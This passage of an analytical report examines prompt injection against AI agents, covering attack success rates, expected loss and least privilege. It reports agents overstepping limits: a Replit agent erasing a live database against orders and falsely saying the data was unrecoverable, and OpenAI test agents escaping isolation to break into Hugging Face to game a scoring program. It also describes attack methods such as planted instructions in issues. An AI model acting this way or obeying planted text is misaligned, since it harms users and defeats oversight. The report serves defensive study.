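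Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian conclude, by an informal argument, that no fixed rule can stop all such attacks without blocking some legitimate requests. An agent that ignores all claims of approval will ignore true ones too. Their argument assumes that the agent can't check the claim when it decides. If the assistant could look up the refund in the company's own approval records, it wouldn't have to rely on the email. The premise about instructions and data is therefore too narrow. The attack depends on the model being unable to tell reliably which text should influence its next action.

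### Why language models are harder to secure than classifiers

In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang, Carlini and colleagues (2025) compare attacks on language models with the older attacks on classifiers and argue that the new problems are harder in three respects.

Attacks on language models are harder to define than attacks on image classifiers. In a typical study of image classifiers, the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255, and succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong label. An attacker can send a language model any text, and people may disagree about whether its answer is harmful. This disagreement matters less for prompt injection than for jailbreaks, because a test can check whether the agent took a forbidden action, such as sending an email.

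Attacks on language models are also harder to defend against than attacks on image classifiers. Researchers can find attacks on an image classifier by following its gradients, then train the classifier on them. This kind of search is inefficient for text because text comes in separate words, and when Rando and colleagues wrote, people still found better attacks than programs did. GPT-Red has weakened this part of the argument by finding more working attacks than human testers did on the same contest scenarios.

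Finally, progress is harder to evaluate. A test of an agent needs realistic tools and tasks, and companies often change their models without announcing it, so two researchers may not be testing the same system. Carlini says in the talk that checking a new defence for image classifiers takes two days, and that nobody knows how to do the same for a language model.

None of this proves that agents are easier to fool. If researchers struggle to search for attacks, criminals may struggle too. Carlini also concedes that defending text could be easier, because a text has far fewer possible variations than an image with a million continuous values. Carlini mainly worries that we wouldn't know whether a defence had worked.

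Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to breach with average attacks, but they see hardly any improvement against the worst ones. The later conference version has a blunter subtitle, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. The subtitle is hard to defend as a general statement after GPT-Red, because OpenAI measured its gains against a strong attacker that could adapt. The worst attacks are still a concern for agents, because a single success may be enough to leak a file.

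### Authority that the attacker lacks

The premise about authority is false for some agents. An agent that only reports the weather from a public website has no access that would be useful to an attacker. The mailbox assistant does, because it can open the company's price list and the competitor can't.

David C repeats a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, the assistant would lose access to the company drive as soon as it opened the competitor's email. It could still send a note to the warehouse, since anyone outside the company can do that.

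The rule would also block some useful work. If the employee asks whether the price in Hartmann's latest email matches the company's price list, the assistant needs the stranger's text and the private file at the same time. It could read the file first, but the prices would then be in the model's input when it read the email, and text planted there could lead the model to disclose them.

An attacker doesn't always need the agent's authority to act. Greshake and colleagues made Bing Chat give false summaries of what it had found. If the mailbox assistant falsely reported that Hartmann had cancelled the delivery, the employee might order the goods elsewhere. The attacker would then rely on the employee's trust in the assistant and authority to place orders.

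### Whether anything checks the action

At Tymshare, the operating system checked the compiler's permission before the compiler overwrote the bills, but this didn't stop the overwrite because the permission was valid. The outgoing mail server in the price-list attack has the same weakness. It checks that the assistant may send mail, but not that the employee wanted this email to go to this address.

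A better check would compare the call with something the attacker can't change. For instance, the developer's program could hold every email to an address outside the company until the employee approves the recipient. The program would hold the email however convincing the planted text was, because it doesn't interpret that text. David C recommends such safeguards over trying to keep malicious content away from the model. Pant and colleagues' proof doesn't apply to these safeguards, because it covers only decisions that the model makes itself.

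A second language model that reviews each call is a less independent check if it reads the same planted text. Nasr and colleagues found texts that got past both a detector and the main model, even when they combined several detectors. The reviewer might do better if it received only the employee's request and the proposed call, though it would then have less information about why the assistant chose that recipient.

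A deployer can make this premise false for a particular action more easily than the other three, because ordinary code can refuse a call every time. But that code will sometimes refuse a call the employee wanted. Keeping records is less disruptive but usually helps only after the fact. David C notes that attackers often need several tries, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal an attack early, but an attack that works the first time leaves only a record of a valid account sending an email.

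## Whether more actions make attacks succeed more often

Warnings that broad action sets are dangerous usually combine two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that an attack is more likely to succeed against an agent that can do more, and the second is that a successful attack on such an agent does more harm.

The claim that more actions make attacks more likely to succeed is difficult to test. Researchers have compared agents with chatbots, and agents of different designs with each other, but these systems differ in much more than the number of actions they can take.

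### How breadth could help an attacker

An attack through planted text has to get past three stages. The agent has to read the text, the model has to follow it, and the calls that the model then makes have to achieve what the attacker wanted. The chance of success is the product

P(success) = P(read) × P(follow) × P(achieve)

where each term assumes that the earlier stages have gone the attacker's way.

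A larger action set could raise any of the three. Giving the mailbox assistant fetch_page adds web pages to the emails in its input, so it will probably read planted text more often. More tools also tend to lead to longer tasks and longer inputs, and the model may then lose track of what the employee asked for. And if the company's mail server blocks emails containing the price list to outside addresses, an attacker may still get the prices out in a web address that fetch_page requests.

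An attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal, so it is by definition zero if the agent has no way to carry out that goal. It is still an open question whether adding tools beyond those the attack needs affects the rate.

The success rates of extra routes don't simply add up, either. Suppose 2% of planted messages can get the assistant to email the prices, and 5% can get it to leak them through a web address. An attacker who has practised on a copy of the product will choose the web address every time and succeed in 5% of attempts, not 7%.

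Some additions even work against the attacker, such as a tool for checking a claimed refund approval in the company's own records.

### A 1% chance, a hundred times over

If each encounter with planted text gives the attacker a 1% chance and the encounters are independent, the chance of at least one success in n encounters is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each planted text independently has a 1% chance of fooling the model, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% over 10 encounters and 63% over 100. If fetch_page doubled the number of planted texts that the assistant reads in a year from 100 to 200, the chance would rise from 63% to 87%, even though the model was no easier to fool. To keep the risk over 100 encounters below 5%, the model would have to resist all but about one attack in 2,000.

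This is probably the best argument that breadth makes a successful attack more likely. But n in the formula is the number of encounters with planted text, not the number of messages. If one message in a thousand contains an attack, the assistant encounters its hundredth attack after roughly 100,000 messages.

The calculation is weakest in assuming that attempts are independent. If one attack text in a hundred always works on a model and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is 1%. An attacker who picks one text at random and sends it a hundred times has a 1% chance of success, because every copy gets the same response. The chance rises to 63% if the attacker picks at random again before each attempt.

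Real models fall between these extremes. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) measured how often a small open model obeyed planted tool calls, and used the results to calculate the chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed. That chance was more than 99% for independent attempts and 93.6% for ten copies of one prompt.

Tests of a much stronger model show more clustering. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios, and that 9.26% of the attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent and succeeded at that rate, the chance of all 200 failing in a given scenario would be less than one in a hundred million, yet all 200 failed in nine of the 40 scenarios. In a browsing test with ten attempts on each of 110 scenarios, 2.64% of attempts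 succeeded. Independent attempts would have succeeded at least once in about 26 of the scenarios, but they did so in only 10.

Some situations are evidently much easier to attack than others. If attempts are otherwise independent, this variation makes the chance of at least one success lower than the formula gives. An attacker who learns from failures raises that chance, because later attempts are more likely to succeed than earlier ones. A company therefore can't calculate its own yearly risk from a published average without knowing how much its tasks and attackers vary.

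### Text the agent never reaches

Adding entry points increases the number of encounters only if the agent uses them. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) gave 20 office tasks, each solvable with three tool calls, to an agent built on GPT-4o-mini and varied which tool's result contained the planted text. Of the 20 attacks at each position, 12 succeeded when the text was in the first result, 4 when it was in the second, and 2 when it was in the third.

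Most of the decline occurred because the agent never saw the text. When the text was in the second result, the agent finished 13 of the 20 tasks before reading that result. When it did read the text, it obeyed 12 times out of 18 in the first result, 4 out of 7 in the second and 2 out of 7 in the third. These numbers are too small to show whether text that arrives later is also less persuasive.

The wording of an attack also affected how often it worked. At the first position, a plainly worded instruction worked in 5 of 20 runs, while one that told the agent it was in "data relay mode" worked in 15. Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed none of the original attacks at any position, partly because it sometimes answered without calling a tool.

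How an agent reaches the text can affect whether an attack succeeds in commercial products too. The fake refrigerator shop fooled Li and colleagues' agents only when the agents reached it through Reddit, although they had the same tools either way. The experiment shows that a browsing agent can be very easy to exploit, but it can't show that the agent's other actions made it easier, because nobody ran the attack on a version with fewer tools.

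More tools could even reduce an agent's exposure to attacks. If the mailbox assistant had a tool for tracking deliveries, it might answer the question about Hartmann's delivery without opening any mail, including the competitor's message.

### The same model in a chat and in a browser

*Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken as Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) reports that models that refuse a harmful request in a chat may attempt it as agents. *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* (Chiang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines which part of the agent is responsible.

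They gave GPT-4o ten harmful requests, such as writing a phishing email to extract someone's personal information, and ran each request three times. They then added the components of a web agent step by step. One component copies the user's request into the system prompt, the part of the input that normally holds the developer's standing instructions. The number of immediate refusals changed as follows:

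| What the model had | Immediate refusals in 30 runs |
|---|---|
| The request alone | 30 |
| The request and a description of the browser actions | 30 |
| The request, repeated in the system prompt | 28 |
| The repeated request and the actions, with the whole sequence planned first | 25 |
| The repeated request and the actions, chosen one at a time | 22 |
| The full web agent, which also sees web pages and its own earlier actions | 16 |

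Describing the browser actions to the model had no detectable effect by itself. There were too few runs to rule out a drop in refusals of up to about ten percentage points, but the result doesn't support the idea that a model becomes compliant simply because it has more actions available.

The actions did make a difference once the request was also in the system prompt. Chiang and colleagues suggest that safety training prepares a model poorly for harmful requests there, and that a list of actions may then distract it from the purpose of the task. Their experiment can't confirm that the list is a distraction, because each version that added the actions also changed how the model planned. The results for planning first and for choosing one action at a time differ by only three runs. The experiment also didn't vary the length of the list.

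Refusals fell again, from 22 to 16, when the agent could see web pages and its past actions. This change gave the agent more to read and let it revise its approach after each result. In some runs the agent first refused but later carried on with the request.

The full agent completed the harmful task in 10 of 30 runs on mock websites. On real websites it refused immediately less often, in only 3 runs, but completed the task in just one, probably because real pages are harder to operate. Counting refusals would therefore make real websites look more dangerous than mock ones, while counting completed attacks would make them look safer.

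All of this concerns a malicious user. Refusal training teaches a model to recognise requests that are harmful in themselves, but planted text may ask for something that would be acceptable from the employee, such as forwarding a file. Giving a model a browser could therefore make it easier to talk into phishing without making it easier to hijack through an email.

### Acting step by step or from a plan

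*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared two agent designs under prompt injection. One picks each action after reading the last result, which gives planted text a new chance to redirect it each time. The other writes a plan before it reads anything, so it has a plan it can keep to when it encounters planted text.

They tested four models on tasks that drew on ten working MCP servers with 122 tools in all, for jobs such as managing cloud systems, databases, files and email. A program generated 100 legitimate requests, which needed 5.67 tools on average, and 50 malicious ones to plant in the content that the agents read. Each model then faced 500 combinations in each design. The attack success rates were:

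| Model | Step by step | From a plan |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% |

The rates are this high partly because the program gave the agents a plausible reason to follow each malicious instruction, and the agents had no added defences. The rates don't measure how often an ordinary attacker would succeed against a commercial product.

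Both designs had the same tools, so the 11.5-point gap comes from how the agents chose their actions, not from how many they had. For three of the four models, this supports the idea that acting step by step makes an attack more likely to succeed. The fourth, DeepSeek-V3, was slightly more vulnerable with a plan. Zhang and colleagues also note that planning makes an agent less able to handle the unexpected, and that ability is often the reason for using an agent.

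The kind of action also affected the results. Attacks that tampered with someone's workspace, for instance by mislabelling unfinished tasks, had the highest success rate in most of the tests. When an attack called for something irreversible, the models were more likely to notice and ask for confirmation, especially when working from a plan. An agent with many minor actions could therefore fall for more attacks than an agent with a few drastic ones. The study gave each agent the servers its task needed and didn't compare smaller and larger sets of tools on the same task, so it can't show whether the number of tools made a difference.

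### Testing the model apart from the agent

An agent's model produces each output from the input for that call alone, whatever tools the agent has. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as a function m that turns its whole input, the context C, into an output m(C). An attacker who inserts the text a changes the context to C(a), and the attack works at that step if m(C(a)) is the output the attacker wanted.

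A larger action set can therefore change how readily a model follows planted instructions only by changing the model's context. The context might contain a longer list of tools, or results from calls that an agent with fewer tools wouldn't have made. If it contains neither, a thousand extra tools in a searchable library can't affect that call to the model.

Bazinska and colleagues built a benchmark called b3 on this basis. It freezes an agent when an attack arrives and tests the model's next output, instead of running the whole agent. The benchmark covers ten applications, each with three levels of protection. The attacks come from an online game in which 947 people tried to break the applications. The players submitted 194,331 different attacks. Bazinska and colleagues chose the 210 best and ran them against 31 models, five times each.

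Larger models were not reliably safer than smaller ones from the same family. Reasoning before answering usually helped, except with the very smallest models. The ranking also depended on the attacker's goal, so a model that protects its instructions well may do less well against attacks that try to trigger a tool call.

The quality of the attacks made a large difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 210 chosen attacks scored 0.56 on average, while the attacks the team released publicly scored 0.18. Two tests of the same agent could easily differ by that much just because one used stronger attacks.

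The benchmark measures only P(follow), not the other factors in the product. Bazinska and colleagues point out that it can show how a poisoned document affects the model but not how likely the agent is to retrieve that document. It also doesn't vary the number of tools in the same situation, which would have been a simple way to test whether a longer list makes a model more likely to follow injected instructions.

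### Coding, browsing and computer use

If having more actions made attacks succeed more often, agents with general-purpose tools should be the easiest to hijack. Anthropic publishes separate results for several kinds of agent. The results for Fable 5.1 date from September 2026, two months before the release of its successor, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

One set of results comes from a benchmark that Gray Swan runs, with 1,804 attacks from its public contests. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases when the agent operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it made ordinary tool calls. Other tests used attackers that adapt to the scenarios, or attacks that professional testers had developed on an older Claude model. None of these tests included Anthropic's extra safeguards against injection:

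| Agent and attacker | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier version of Shade | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Computer use, Shade | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing, professional testers | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |

The two sets of results rank coding and computer use in opposite orders. Computer use was the weakest area in the benchmark and the strongest in the tests with Shade. The 0.0% for ordinary tool calls fits the idea that narrower tools are safer, but the scenarios also differ in the task, the attacker's goal and whether the planted text appears as plain text or in an image.

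Also, Fable 5.1 often wasn't the model that answered. When one of Anthropic's classifiers detects a possible cybersecurity risk, it can pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the earlier version of Shade, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the coding requests that got a valid response. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself in that test, or on the 2,826 it answered itself in the test with the stronger version. The high rates for coding therefore mostly measure Opus 4.8. Browsing had a milder form of the same problem, since 21 of the 29 successful attacks came through an older model.

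The results for Claude Sonnet 5 show more clearly how much the success rate depends on the attacker. In the same 40 coding scenarios, with reasoning switched on, the earlier version of Shade succeeded in 0.3% of attempts and the stronger version in 19.47%, about 65 times as often.

The choice of model matters on a similar scale. After 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases and against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another developer, in 9.2%. Most of the other models were between 24% and 53%. The number of tools would have to have a very large effect to be noticeable among these differences. Extra safeguards can also hide such an effect. With Anthropic's strongest protections on, none of 1,100 browsing attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded, while the stronger version of Shade succeeded in 12.80% of coding attempts against less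 complete protections.

### What a clean test would need

A clean test would use the same model, task and planted text, and change only the tools. With the mailbox assistant, researchers could keep the employee's question about Hartmann and the competitor's email, and compare the original six tools with several variations:

| Change to the tools | What a change in the success rate would show |
|---|---|
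| Add fifty tools that neither the task nor the attack needs | whether a longer list makes the model more obedient |
| Remove fetch_page and keep send_mail | whether a second route out helps the attacker |
| Add a tool whose results also contain planted text | whether another entry point leads to more encounters |

Every version would need read_file and send_mail, since some of the attacks would otherwise be impossible. The employee's task would also have to be solvable in each version, because an agent that gets stuck may read more untrusted text or give up before it reaches any. The researchers should record separately whether the agent read the text, whether it tried to obey it and whether the attack achieved its goal. They should also let the attacker adapt to each version. A text refined against six tools might fail against 56 merely because it was written for a different input.

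If the true success rate rose from 1% to 2%, such a test would need about 2,300 independent attempts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Repeated attempts at one task tend to have similar outcomes, so they provide less information than the same number of independent attempts.

The closest comparison is a small pilot in *Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026), a study mainly about the cost and speed of tool calls. Rai ran an agent built on one open model, Qwen3.8-27B, 108 times in each of three set-ups, using six tasks in a simulated company with 42 tools. When the agent saw every tool and made ordinary calls, 14.8% of the attacks succeeded. When it searched for tools and called them from a program, 9.3% succeeded. When a second model first selected about 2.4 tools for each task and the agent called those from a program, none succeeded.

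Rai explains that the fall from 14.8% to zero happened largely because so few tools were selected that the agent usually couldn't call the ones the attack required. The pilot confirms that an attack fails without the tools it needs, but it isn't evidence that the model had become harder to fool. The difference between 14.8% and 9.3% is six runs, which could be due to chance, and the agent could reach all 42 tools in both set-ups. Only one style of planted text worked, and Rai wrote all of the attacks.

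Rai's main experiment also had a set-up in which the model saw a short list of tools and called them in the ordinary way, but the pilot reports no attacks on it. If the attacker's tools had been kept on the short list, comparing attacks on this set-up with attacks on the full list would have been close to a clean test of whether more tools make attacks succeed more often, because the number of tools would have changed while the form of the calls stayed the same.

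## How much damage a successful attack can do

Extra actions can increase the damage a successful attack does, even if they don't make the attack more likely to succeed. The email that gets the mailbox assistant to send a pointless note to the warehouse could, with different wording, get it to send the price list to a competitor.

The severity of an attack is the amount of harm it does. It depends on the attack's reach (how many people, files and systems it affects), on whether anyone can undo the harm, on how fast the harm happens and on how easily someone can detect it. Three effects from the company's mailbox differ on all four:

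| Effect | Reach | Can anyone undo it? | Speed | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter quarantines a customer's order | one message | yes, for up to 30 days | one message at a time | the customer, when nobody replies |
| The assistant deletes an employee's mail | one mailbox | yes, if there is a backup | hundreds of messages in minutes | the employee, probably that day |
| The assistant sends out the price list | anyone who gets a copy | no | complete in seconds | perhaps nobody |

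Early detection helps only if there is still harm to prevent. If someone notices the deletions halfway through, the company keeps half the mail. But once the price list has left the company, finding out a minute later is hardly better than finding out a month later. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions appear irreversible, but that figure describes ordinary use, and an attacker can deliberately choose irreversible actions.

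### Expected loss

A company can combine frequency and severity in one figure:

expected loss = n × p × L

Here n is the number of encounters with planted text in a year, p is the chance that an encounter leads to a successful attack, and L is the average loss from a success. Suppose the filter and the assistant each face 1,000 attacks a year, with these invented figures:

| | Attacks (n) | Chance of success (p) | Loss per success (L) | Expected loss |
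|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 1,000 | 10% | $50 | $5,000 |
| Assistant | 1,000 | 1% | $50,000 | $500,000 |

Attacks fool the assistant a tenth as often as they fool the filter, but each success does a thousand times as much damage, so the expected damage per attack is a hundred times higher. To match the filter's expected damage, the assistant would have to resist all but one attack in 10,000.

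The multiplication assumes that every success costs another $50,000, though it doesn't require the attacks to be independent. But a competitor who already has the price list gains nothing from a second copy. If only the first leak matters, 1,000 independent attempts at 1% will almost certainly produce at least one, so the expected loss is about $50,000, which is ten times the filter's figure instead of a hundred times.

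An average can also hide the outcome that a company most needs to avoid. A small firm might absorb a loss of $5,000 every year and go bankrupt after a single loss of $500,000. It therefore also needs to know the largest loss that one attack could cause. If h measures harm, the limits are

classifier: L ≤ max { h(g(1)), …, h(g(k)) }

agent: L ≤ max { h(s) : s in R(s₀, n) }

where g(1) to g(k) are again the effects of the labels on a given input, and R(s₀, n) the states within the agent's reach (here n counts calls, not attacks). A wrong label can do no more harm than the worst label would do to that input. An agent can do as much harm as the worst sequence of calls within its reach. An administrator can read the filter's worst case off the settings page, but someone has to search for the assistant's worst sequence and may not find it.

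### What attackers gain from fooling a classifier

CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product, used machine learning to score programs and blocked those that looked malicious. In July 2019, the security company Skylight Cyber reported that it could get malicious programs past the product by adding text copied from a popular video game. This worked on all of the top ten malicious programs of May 2019 and on nearly 90% of a larger sample of 384.

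Few attacks on agents succeed that often, but the attacker gained only the label "safe", which let the program run as it would have on a computer without the product. The attacker still had to write or buy the malicious program and get it onto the machine, and any damage came from that program. A smaller action set wouldn't have helped, because the product could only block a program or let it run.

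Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked what real attackers would gain from the subtle changes to images that many researchers study. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over instead of calculating a pattern of stickers that people will overlook. The same reasoning applies to severity, because the harm an attack adds is the difference between what the attacker can do with it and what they could have done more easily without it.

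By this test, fooling the phishing filter is worth fairly little, since a phisher can also reach an employee by text message or phone. Hijacking the assistant is worth more, because the competitor would otherwise have to break into the company's systems or bribe someone to get the price list, which may be much harder.

Some classifiers can do serious harm without an attacker. On 21 April 2010, an update made McAfee's antivirus software label svchost.exe, a file that Windows needs, as a virus. The software quarantined the file, and Windows XP computers in many countries lost their network connections or restarted repeatedly. Some hospitals in Rhode Island postponed operations and turned away less urgent patients.

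McAfee's scanner compared files with known patterns and could take very few actions. One of them, quarantine, was harmless for most files but disastrous for this essential Windows file, and the same mistake happened on thousands of machines at once. A rule that the scanner could never quarantine essential Windows files would have prevented it. This wrong label probably did more damage than the best-known attack on an agent so far.

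### The Cline compromise

That attack involved Cline, an open-source coding agent with millions of installations. Its developers keep the code on GitHub, where users file issues such as bug reports. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company added an agent built on Claude in December 2025 to sort these issues. The agent could use a command line, and any GitHub user could start it by filing an issue. A stranger could therefore get the agent to run their code by planting an instruction in an issue.

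The agent could edit issues and read Cline's code, but it couldn't change the code. However, its sorting job shared storage with another job that published a new version of Cline every night and held the keys needed to publish it. An attacker who controlled the sorting job could use the shared storage to take over the publishing job and copy its keys.

Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company (adnanthekhan, 2026, *Clinejection*). Khan published the findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. Cline then began to cancel the exposed keys, but for npm, a registry from which developers install software, it deleted the wrong key and left the exposed one active.

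At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used that key to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program. According to both Cline and the official advisory, which OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026) reproduces, the only addition was a script that also installed OpenClaw, legitimate software that users hadn't asked for. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. Likhith (2026), writing for the security company StepSecurity, counts about 4,000 downloads of the altered version.

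StepSecurity's monitoring system flagged the change 14 minutes after publication, but the altered version stayed available for about eight hours. The attack could also have reached far more users, because Cline had recently celebrated five million installations and the exposed keys included those for its code-editor extensions, which many users update automatically. Cline correctly replaced those keys on 9 February. If an intruder had used them before then to distribute a program that stole passwords, the losses could have been very large.

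Khan calls the agent the most obvious path for the intruder, though nobody has proved that the intruder got in that way. Khan found signs of tampering in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February. In Khan's tests on a copy of the project, the agent ran the planted code every time.

Access to the command line made the harm possible, and a narrower set of actions would almost certainly have blocked this route. An agent that sorts issues needs to read them and attach labels. Khan advised Cline to remove the command line and the tools for writing and editing files. Cline scrapped the agent and said that any future automation of this kind would be read-only, with no command line. Deleting the right key on 9 February would also have prevented the altered release, though not the earlier theft.

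### Planted instructions on the web and on GitHub

Most instructions that people plant on the web are meant to get much less than the publishing keys of a popular program. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses collected in October 2025 and confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387 instructions.

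More than half of these, 8,469, were meant to make a model produce nonsense. Website owners wrote many of the others in self-defence. About 4,100 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted text, and about 3,100 were meant to expose automated visitors. Another 157 contained commands, such as one to delete a database, and only 13 were meant to extract confidential data.

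Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the instructions they had found and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. The models followed the instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for commercial models such as GPT. The models had no tools, so the test measures how often they followed the instructions, not how much damage an agent would have done.

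Google searched the same kind of web archive and also found mainly pranks, attempts to influence search results and efforts to keep AI systems away. The few attempts at theft were crude. But the number of cases Google classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Both searches relied on known phrases and missed most social media, so the true numbers are higher.

Attackers on GitHub aim at more valuable targets. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) examined 142.7 million issues, comments and proposed code changes. They found 2,281 hidden texts addressed to AI systems, most of them written by projects to coordinate their own agents. Only 43, or one for every 3.3 million items examined, were attacks on someone else's agent. Of those, 19 tried to steal secrets such as access keys, 16 tried to put the agent to work for the attacker, and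 8 tried to forge the agent's verdict on an issue or a code change.

Attempts to steal data therefore made up 0.8% of the planted texts on GitHub and 0.08% of those on the web. The tenfold gap is only approximate because the two studies searched in different ways, but it is plausible, since a web page may reach a chatbot that can only write a summary, while an issue often reaches an agent with a command line and access keys. The security company Forcepoint, cited in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, also points out that the impact of these attacks grows with the AI's privileges.

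The average of one attack in 3.3 million items is a poor guide to how often a particular project will be attacked. At that rate, an agent that reads 10,000 items a year would encounter an attack about once in 330 years. But the public project for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, received four attacks between March and August 2026. More than half of the 43 attacks targeted the agents that maintainers use to sort issues, review code or run automated jobs, and some included the names of the target's actual tools.

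When Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks on five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. None worked after the researchers removed the comments that GitHub hides from human readers. The census looked only for instructions in such comments, so it would have missed instructions in an issue's title, where Khan put the test attack on Cline.

### A deleted database

An agent can also do serious harm without being attacked. Stein mentions agents that mistakenly deleted live databases and exposed the records of hundreds of thousands of patients, and attributes these mistakes to tools that allow irreversible actions.

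In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit. Although he had told the agent to make no more changes, it ran a command that erased the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then said nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin succeeded in restoring it.

The agent did the damage by writing to the live database. A narrower set of actions would have prevented this, because an agent that is still building an application can work on a test copy. Replit announced afterwards that it would separate test and live databases automatically. The agent could then still erase a database, but only test data would be lost. Lemkin's instruction had not limited what the agent could do, since it was only more text in the model's input.

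The expected-loss formula also works for mistakes if n counts tasks instead of planted texts. An agent that makes such a mistake once in 100,000 tasks will make it about ten times in a million. The case also suggests that Stein's word "irreversible" is too strong for some deletions, since whether a deletion is permanent depends on the backups. An agent's own statement is poor evidence of whether backups exist.

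### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the test measured how well models could break into software, and that the agents ran with fewer safeguards than the company's public products. OpenAI had cut off their direct internet access and meant them to work separately, but they could install software packages through an internal service that was connected to the internet. They misused this service to exchange messages and reach other companies' systems.

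*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could trick it, but the attack didn't improve their scores.

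The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that they accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. It reports no evidence that they tampered with public models. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

The agents set up the message board for the attack on 8 July and were running code at Hugging Face by 11 July. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. Three days later, an alert at OpenAI led to the discovery of the agents' role. An OpenAI team had seen an agent using the internet without permission in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realize how much the agents were communicating.

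The break-in was possible because the agents could install packages through a service with internet access. OpenAI could have closed that route by supplying the packages beforehand and disconnecting the service. It couldn't have removed the command line as well, because the agents needed it for their task, which was to break into software.

A narrower set of actions is less likely to have prevented this break-in than the Cline compromise. OpenAI had rebuilt the package service and tightened its access controls by 8 July, but the agents got back onto the internet that same day through flaws that no list of tools would have included. A model that is good at finding such flaws can take more actions than its deployer intended, and an estimate of the worst possible loss has to allow for that.

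### Missing base rates

Incident reports can show that a kind of harm is possible, and often which action caused it, but not how common the harm is. To calculate that, researchers would need to divide the number of incidents by the number of similar deployments, and nobody has either figure. A project whose agent had command-line access and sorted issues for a year without trouble has no reason to publish a report.

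Companies may also keep quiet when something goes wrong. METR acknowledges that its investigation might discourage AI companies from inviting outside researchers after serious incidents, and that this concern affected editing decisions. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says it withheld nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report points out. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically.

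Adding published flaws that led to no known losses to a list of incidents would make losses look more common than they are. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, became famous although Microsoft knew of no customer who had lost data through it.

Comparing the harm from agents and classifiers is even harder. If a phishing filter misses a message and an employee then pays a false invoice, the company will probably record the loss as fraud rather than as a classifier failure. A break-in by 700 agents, by contrast, gets news coverage, partly because it is new. Counting published cases would therefore exaggerate agents' share of the harm by an amount nobody can estimate.

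The GitHub census avoids part of this problem because it also counts the millions of items that contained no attack, which gives an estimate of how often attackers try. The replays estimate how often the attacks might work on five chosen models, but they don't measure how many of the 43 attacks succeeded against their real targets, or how much damage those successes did.

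## Giving agents fewer actions and asking for approval

A company that doesn't know how often attackers will target its assistant can still limit what they could make it do. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) gives the classic rule, least privilege, which is that each program and user should have only "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2005) quotes the passage along with its reasons, which are that having fewer privileges limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves privileged programs fewer ways to interfere with one another.

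The rule is easy to apply to the phishing filter because its job never changes. It needs to read incoming messages and move some to quarantine. The assistant's job depends on the request. It needs all six tools to handle everything employees might ask, but only read_mail to summarise one message. A company that sets privileges once for the whole deployment will therefore give the assistant more than most requests require.

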